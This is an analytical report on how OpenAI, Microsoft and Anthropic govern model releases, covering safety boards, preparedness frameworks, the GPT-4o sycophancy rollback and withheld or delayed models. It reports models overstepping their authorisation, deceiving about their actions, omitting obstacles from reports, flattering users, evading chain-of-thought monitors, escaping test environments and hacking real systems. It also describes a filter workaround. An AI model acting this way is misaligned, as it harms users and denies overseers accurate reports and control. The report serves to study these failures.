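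Peters also reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then had the safety board review the model as a precaution. She did not name the model in the reported testimony, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

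Her testimony is documented, but whether Altman lied remains disputed. Asked under cross-examination whether he had misled people he worked with, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reports. That general defence does not explain what he thought Kwon had decided. Kwon might, for instance, have given a narrow legal opinion that Altman took to be broader.

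Murati now runs a competing AI company, and another is owned by Musk, whose lawyers were trying to discredit Altman. But she testified under penalty of perjury. She also criticised the directors for firing Altman, saying it put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", so she was not simply taking their side. She said her complaint was entirely about management.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure, so we can't infer from the verdict who was right about the safety board.

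The dispute also involved a reasonable question about whether a new version of GPT-4 needed its own review, since a company could argue that GPT-4 had already passed one. On Srivastava's sliding scale, the answer would depend on how much the model had changed. Engineers have to establish that, although a legal department can interpret the agreement between the companies.

### When a test counts as a deployment

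Microsoft's rule applied before a model's "first release", and OpenAI's description covered decisions to "deploy". It is unclear from either whether a small trial on real users, such as the India test, counts.

There are good reasons to treat trials leniently. A company can stop a trial quickly and may learn things from it that no laboratory test would reveal. Microsoft listed gradual release among the safeguards for Bing's chatbot. A search company also runs so many experiments that a joint board required to examine every one would either delay harmless changes or start approving experiments without reading about them.

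But a trial that is small relative to the whole product can still reach many people. If Bing had a million daily users in a country and showed the new model to 1% of them, 10,000 people a day would see its answers. According to Madhyamam Online's headline, the users in India did not know they were testing GPT-4, so they had no particular reason to be careful with its answers or to report a strange one to the people responsible.

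An early version may also be riskier than the finished model, because developers usually do much of the safety training late. Approval of the final GPT-4 would therefore be little evidence that the version tested in India was safe. The usual argument for staged release depends on someone having already judged the model safe enough for the first stage, and nobody on the safety board had done so for the test in India.

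A sensible rule would treat a model as deployed once its answers reach people outside the two companies who have not agreed to test it. Every such trial would then be reviewed, though how thoroughly could depend on its size. For a week-long trial, one reviewer from each company might check which version users will see, what could go wrong and who can switch it off. Microsoft has said that the safety board later approved the India tests, which suggests that the company came to regard them as within the board's remit.

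The companies' newer documents distinguish stages of development and release somewhat more clearly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, where the company keeps models in contained environments, from internal and external deployment. Under those categories, giving Bing's users access to a model would be external deployment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists phased release as a safeguard for models with new or advanced capabilities, and describes sharing them first with "defined groups of trusted users", which is quite different from selecting some of the people using a search engine.

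### What a technical block would have prevented

A technical block could have stopped the India test and would have made the GPT-4 Turbo dispute easier to settle, but it would not have corrected what the directors believed about the three enhancements.

Microsoft could have configured Bing's servers to block any model without the safety board's digital signature, as Google's Binary Authorization can block unsigned software. The early GPT-4 would have had its own digest and no signature, so the flight could not have started, whether or not it counted as a "deployment". But Microsoft would have had to apply the block to experiments as well as full launches. If its engineers had put test traffic on an exemption list, they would in effect have decided that tests were not deployments, in a configuration file that the safety board might never have seen.

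The bigger obstacle is that Microsoft controlled Bing and the cloud it ran on. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. A company that has the weights can run the model without asking its developer. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum post, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models, its caution may matter less than Microsoft's decisions. The author also doubted that Microsoft had full, immediate access, and complained that neither company had explained the arrangement.

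Microsoft would therefore have had to install a block on its own deployments and give OpenAI a say over when to lift it. That would be a lot to ask of a company that had invested billions in OpenAI, but without the block, joint review depended on each company's willingness to submit its plans. When Microsoft did not submit its plans, OpenAI could either complain to its most important partner or let the matter go.

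With GPT-4 Turbo, a block would have required a signed exemption from anyone who thought a review unnecessary, because the new model's digest would differ from GPT-4's and the old approval would not carry over. Murati could have looked for Kwon's signature instead of comparing two conversations. The review took place because she doubted what she had been told and had the authority to insist, whereas a more junior employee might have taken the chief executive's word for it.

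The directors complained about being misinformed, not about the release of two unapproved enhancements, which a block might have prevented. They relied on a spoken assurance until Toner asked for the documents. Sending them the safety board's decisions directly, including refusals, conditions and pending cases, would have been much simpler than a block and would have let them check Altman's summary against the record in a few minutes. They could also have seen that there was no entry for India, but only if they already knew that a test was under way there.

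### Whether the safety board still exists

It is unclear whether the safety board still operates. Neither company seems to have announced its closure, even though they have since renegotiated their partnership and OpenAI has completed its conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board's role "may evolve" as the company developed its own framework for dangerous capabilities.

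Each company now describes its own process. By February 2025, OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee that could delay a major release until the committee was satisfied (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's 2026 framework calls for testing the company's most advanced models for signs of dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment, then at least every six months. A model that Microsoft rates as high or critical risk needs further review and safeguards before release.

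These processes do not obviously replace a joint decision. Microsoft's framework also covers other developers' models if Microsoft substantially retrains them, using more than a third of the original's computing power. An OpenAI model that Microsoft put into Bing with only light changes would not meet that test. Microsoft's general reviews, such as those for Sensitive Uses, could still cover the model, but OpenAI would not necessarily have a vote.

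A joint board with OpenAI would also cover less of Microsoft's business now than in 2023. Copilot Cowork, for example, runs on Anthropic's models, so its release would not have needed the board's approval even if the board still meets.

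## Two OpenAI decisions, one to release and one to withhold

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off. The update flattered users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In September 2026 the company withheld a far more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI made both decisions through its own release process, which is separate from the joint board with Microsoft.

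### Who decides at OpenAI

The main rulebook is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

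Each kind has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too.

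A release then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for more evidence, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much residual risk is left.
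4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can overrule the chief executive, but only if it hears about a problem in time, and the dispute over GPT-4's enhancements suggests that it may not. One useful safeguard is that any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so quite a few people could find out if the chief executive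 overruled the group.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stay more protective than the other company. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But OpenAI would be judging the risk just when it had most to gain from a faster release.

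*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the second version clearly better than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. One objection was that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This criticism seems fair, because the central requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether they do.

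In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (also the name of Microsoft's framework), to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high, and to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what might change that conclusion. The document also covers loss of control, with tiers based partly on a model's ability to deceive and to act without authorisation. OpenAI describes most of those tiers as exploratory.

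OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that level for a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the update was under way. If Astra was already Critical in early August, the update was later than OpenAI had expected.

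### The GPT-4o update

The Preparedness Framework, whose second version OpenAI had published ten days earlier, had little bearing on the GPT-4o update. Flattery is not a tracked capability, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the list. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) disagreed about that removal. The Framework normally applies to an update of an existing model only if the update might reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover.

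OpenAI explained what happened in a review of its own, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Before an update like this one, the company used several checks:

- automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness;
- hands-on sessions, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model;
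- safety tests, mostly of whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and of how the model answers questions on subjects such as suicide;
- an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

Frontier models also went through red teaming and tests for severe risks. OpenAI had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. Its pre-deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

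The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how that can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when the ratings count for one third, and a team that adjusts several signals at once could easily pass that point without noticing.

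The automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had reacted positively. The review describes this decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval with flattery would pass easily. A bigger trial would only have measured users' preferences more precisely. If 55% of 10,000 people preferred the new version, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, and with a million people it would be about a tenth of a point. Neither result would show whether the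 answers were good for users. The expert testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI gave them less weight because they had no numbers to support their judgment.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, so the update still reached a great many people.

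OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and problems with personality. It would do so based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users opt in to trying new versions early, and announce even small updates. It had not properly announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

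The promise about testers' impressions directly addresses the mistake, but it is hard to enforce because no written rule can specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy. OpenAI's review also omits how many testers objected and who made the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same people would decide differently next time.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. It released the model to the public two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. A Critical rating therefore raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet, but does not by itself keep a model off the market.

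OpenAI planned to follow this with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model carries out without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

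Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and in some cases it went beyond its task by using outside tools and services without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had or hadn't done. If a user asked an agent with the first fault to tidy a shared calendar, it might cancel a colleague's meeting to resolve a clash. An agent with both faults might then report that it had changed nothing important.

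Each fault makes the other worse. A user can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent reports it, and a false report matters less if the agent has stayed within its limits. Microsoft relies on Cowork's approval step for its own agent, but that step protects a user only if the preview matches what the agent is about to do.

In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, Beaumont (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. This suggests that the improvement and the fault may have had the same source. An agent that keeps trying is more useful when a software bug blocks it, but more dangerous when it is blocked because somebody deliberately withheld permission.

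There is little published evidence. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and the other on reporting its actions. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores or the scores it needed to pass. OpenAI already had tests of both kinds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, including a test of how a model behaves when its search tool is broken. If OpenAI used the same tests again, it could have published a direct comparison of the two models.

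News reports also differed on what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay and Gangwar called it a cancellation, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model. By early November, OpenAI's newsroom page listed two other models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so OpenAI had withheld one model, not the whole series.

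Three researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the decision but wanted more than the company's own assurances. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to establish how OpenAI reached its decision. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the problem, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement held outside those tests.

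Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated the point. But he acknowledged that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The comparison is only partly right, because carmakers have standard tests and published limits for braking distance, but nobody has set an equivalent limit for how often an agent may exceed its instructions.

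### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model is also at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), particularly those involving agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on that work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seems to cover this behaviour.

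That finding is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that says it has finished a report, without mentioning that it couldn't open half the files, has also misled the user about its work. There are several ways to reconcile the two decisions:

- GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse at reporting its actions.
- OpenAI may consider leaving out an obstacle less serious than making a false statement about an action.
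- It may have been willing to accept one weakness in reporting from a model that stayed within its authority, but not both faults together.

Any of these would be reasonable. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is right, or rule out that the company applied a lower standard in November.

Two other results affect how reliable the tests are. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In August, OpenAI had introduced this kind of monitoring for all of Astra's work as an agent. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, and can sometimes hide its reasoning from a monitor, good scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI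 is losing ground if it only matches earlier scores, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to get harder. Whether he is right depends on how much the tests overstate good behaviour, which is hard to measure.

Outside testing did change one safeguard before release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested an early variant with the outer filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. The model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological work. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every version had refused these requests with the full production safeguards on, so users would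 have had some protection even without the update.

This is a good example of a check with consequences, and the tester published its own account. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Four days was enough to confirm a repair, but probably not to deal with a serious new problem unless OpenAI was willing to postpone. SecureBio's work covered biology, so it provides no independent evidence about the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

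### Measurements and judgement

The idea that OpenAI learned from GPT-4o and applied the lesson to GPT-6.1 Astra seems partly right. In April 2025, tests for deception did not normally block a launch, but 17 months later deception was one of the two stated reasons for holding back a major model.

But the second decision was easier. The measurements for GPT-4o favoured release, although some testers had doubts. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the measurements had got worse and OpenAI's researchers were worried too, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. The decision therefore did not test OpenAI's most difficult promise of 2025, which was to stop a launch because of testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good.

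A tester who says that a model feels off also gives a manager little to act on, and the manager may suspect that the tester just dislikes the new style. Researchers who can point to a worse score on a named test are much harder to overrule. OpenAI could make testers' doubts harder to dismiss by asking them to record a specific prediction that someone could check within hours, such as "this model will encourage a user who wants to stop taking medication".

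OpenAI faced commercial pressure in both cases, but the pressures are difficult to compare. The GPT-4o update was one of a series of improvements to a popular product, and users liked it, so withholding it because of an impression would have meant keeping a version they seemed to like less. By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a flagship model that it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers missed an improvement but could still buy a recent model.

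OpenAI was under political pressure to be cautious in September 2026. In the week before the announcement, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend a White House meeting of AI executives with President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very awkward. The safety concerns may have been sincere, but the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do under less political pressure and with a competitor about to overtake it.

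No published rule settled either decision. The closest is a section of the Preparedness Framework on misaligned models, which lists claims OpenAI might rely on to show that such a model is safe enough, for instance that it consistently follows instructions or shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have weakened both claims. But OpenAI presents them as examples, and it could have relied on others, such as effective monitoring, so someone had to judge that the results were bad enough to withhold the model. Beaumont's report gives Jain's explanation, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or the name of whoever made the final decision.

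Fixed limits and judgement work better together than alone. GPT-4o might have met a fixed limit on deception despite its flattery, because the flattery involved no false report about an action, and staff under pressure can train a model until it just meets a limit. OpenAI could set the minimum score before it sees the results, so that a failure automatically blocks the release, and still let the Safety Advisory Group refuse a model that passes. Under the current rules, the chief executive can accept a model that fails or refuse one that passes, and the public sees only the outcome.

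### Criticism from former staff

Some former employees doubt that OpenAI's leaders will choose caution when it is expensive. Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Brockman, in a longer reply that Altman also signed, wrote that it would be acceptable to delay releases if models took longer to meet the company's safety standard.

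The GPT-4o update came 11 months after Leike's criticism and fits it fairly well, since OpenAI put users' enthusiasm ahead of its testers' doubts. But the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is what one would expect from Brockman's reply.

Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, objected in April 2025 that OpenAI had quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given further training for a particular purpose). The Preparedness Framework states that such versions will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original model was below the High level, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. This is a sensible way to save effort when the concern is dangerous capabilities, but it is less reassuring about behaviour, because GPT-4o became sycophantic through this kind of further training without becoming any more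 capable of severe harm.

A more recent dispute is over whether OpenAI still has a team that assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. The company could settle much of the argument by stating how many people now do this work and whom they report to.

### Why one refusal proves little

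The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's release process, in which one executive has the final word, can stop a major release. It is much weaker evidence of how often the process stops the models it should.

Suppose ten of a company's planned releases over a few years ought to be stopped. A strict review process that catches 90% of them would almost certainly produce at least one refusal. A poor one that catches only 20% would still produce at least one refusal 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), so a single refusal barely helps us tell the two apart. We would need to know how many of the ten got through, and OpenAI, like the invented company with 1,000 launches, has no direct count of its misses. GPT-4o was one of those misses. It was discovered quickly because the fault was visible in ordinary conversation, but an agent that hides what it has done could go unnoticed for much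 longer.

Outsiders also cannot check whether the refusal was correct. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious harm, or OpenAI might have managed its faults with the monitoring it already had. Publishing the scores would at least let others compare the model with those released before and after it.

A check before release protects people only from what a model does after release. The agents that entered government websites did so before OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Once a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks, the Preparedness Framework requires protection against misaligned models before large-scale use inside the company. That earlier check may matter more for a model that ignores the limits of its task, because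 the model can reach other people's systems while its developer is still testing it.

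## Anthropic's restricted and delayed releases

A company has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it, as OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used several in 2026. It gave one model only to organisations it had chosen, released another with filters that passed some requests to a weaker model, and temporarily limited its own employees' use of a new one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February, sets the rules for such decisions.

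### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The original version defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each with the safeguards needed to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place before a model reached the matching capability.

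If tests showed that the next model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, Anthropic would need filters to block such requests. It would also need better protection for the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. If Anthropic could not provide both, it would have to stop.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The decision therefore involved two people, both from Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk alone. Anthropic employees could report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously.

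The 2025 version also let Anthropic use interim measures before it had to pause. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, for example by sending questions on a dangerous subject to a less capable model.

### What the February 2026 revision removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. The policy also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it commits to do itself, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

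In the nerve agent example, Anthropic could still decide to wait for better filters, but an employee who favored waiting could no longer cite a rule that required it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the revision, argues that the approach never depended on "ironclad" commitments. It says that governments find it easier to require a safeguard if many developers adopt it or agree that it matters. There is some evidence for this, as GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and says that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This defends the policy as a model for legislation, but anyone who wanted to predict whether Anthropic would release a particular model needed the commitments to be firm.

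Some later changes loosened the rules, but on 29 April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By 8 July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), four versions after February's. Frequent revision lets Anthropic correct mistakes quickly but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any one text.

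### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after the revision, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release. The company offered the model to selected technology partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before less careful developers had comparable models.

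With Glasswing, Anthropic set the purpose itself and then chose organisations it trusted to keep to it. In Microsoft's Limited Access scheme, by contrast, the customer declares a use and Microsoft decides whether to accept it. It is unclear what the organisations in Glasswing had to sign, or how Anthropic checked their use of the model.

A simple promise to use Mythos "for defence" would be hard to check, because a bank looking for flaws in its own payment software would type nearly the same requests as a criminal doing the same. A more useful scenario attestation would list the code the organisation is responsible for, so that Anthropic could compare the list with the code the model examined. It should also cover what happens to the findings, because a bank that finds a flaw in a free software library used by thousands of companies knows how to attack all of them until the flaw is fixed.

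*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June, only nine weeks after the restricted release. Amodei probably counted from an earlier date, such as the end of Mythos's training.

Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When most users are harmless, a filter flags many harmless requests by mistake. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attempts to plan an attack, and the filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. It would miss five attempts and send 9,999 harmless requests to the weaker model. Most of those users would still get a usable answer, so Anthropic can use a more sensitive filter than it could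 if it refused every flagged request.

The filters had trouble separating attack from defence. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would repair the vulnerabilities in a program, and a user could work out the original flaw from the repair. The Trump administration treated this as a jailbreak and said that Fable, by then offline for about a week, could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. A complete fix is probably impossible, since a repair shows where the flaw was. Anthropic could make the method slower or limit it to verified customers, but either change would make Fable less useful for ordinary programming.

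### The announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. Four of those steps involve waiting at different stages of a model's life cycle.

| What Anthropic is delaying | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers are below the standard that more capable models need | Until the classifiers improve |
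| Employees' full use of a frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pretraining (the initial training stage) of the next model | Securing model weights and improving alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | A small first step towards a limit on AI improving itself | 14 days after training |

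News accounts disagreed about what the six-week delay covered. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied it to the public release. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) applied it to pretraining. These two appear to be right, because the passage that CyberScoop quotes from Amodei about the release pause contains no fixed period. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) led with the release pause.

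The confusion matters to anyone waiting for a model. The paused releases depend on the classifiers and could come before or after January, but a model whose pretraining starts in January won't be ready for customers until much later.

The release pause works most like a gate, because Anthropic treated a weak misuse classifier as a reason not to launch. A misuse classifier is software that recognises dangerous requests, such as the filter in the Fable example. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, but a model that follows instructions perfectly can still be unsafe to sell if its filter lets too many dangerous requests through.

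A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. If the new model makes a successful attack twice as damaging, the filter must miss half as many attempts to keep the expected harm the same. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" required, but without a published figure for that standard, outsiders cannot tell how far below it the classifiers were or check that they meet it when the releases resume.

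The training delay comes much earlier, before there is a model to test. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is moving over 100 employees to safety and security work, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that Anthropic is replacing other companies' software components with its own. It is sensible to finish this work before training the next model, which would be a more attractive target for theft than the last one.

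Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now loses Anthropic roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reports that shares in Anthropic, which had been listed for 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence about the delay itself. Anthropic may lose less ground than Amodei implied, since OpenAI's leaders wrote a few hours later that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

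Amodei said he would extend the delay if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The company would judge its own progress against a standard it hasn't published.

### Why internal use needs its own gate

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before any customer has it. AI companies now use their own models as agents to write code, run experiments and maintain computer systems, often before anyone outside the company has seen the models.

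Suppose an Anthropic engineer asks a new model to speed up a slow training program and gives it permission to change the code. The model could weaken a safety check to make the program run faster, copy files to a machine it should not use, or alter the data that will train its successor. A review two months later might find that the model was unsafe to sell. By then the changes could be part of several other systems, and people might not know where to look.

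CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Gangwar mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where Python programmers download code.

Anthropic limited employees' use of one frontier model in response to this kind of risk. Amodei wrote that the company "delayed full internal deployment" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is a staged release in which the first group is a small part of the company's own staff. The drawback is that employees without access might have used the model to do their work faster, including work on safety.

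Monitoring is the other main protection. A risk report by Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Offline monitoring normally examines a record after the event, so it can reveal a problem but not prevent it. Checks on pull requests can also prevent problems if the changes cannot take effect until the checks are complete.

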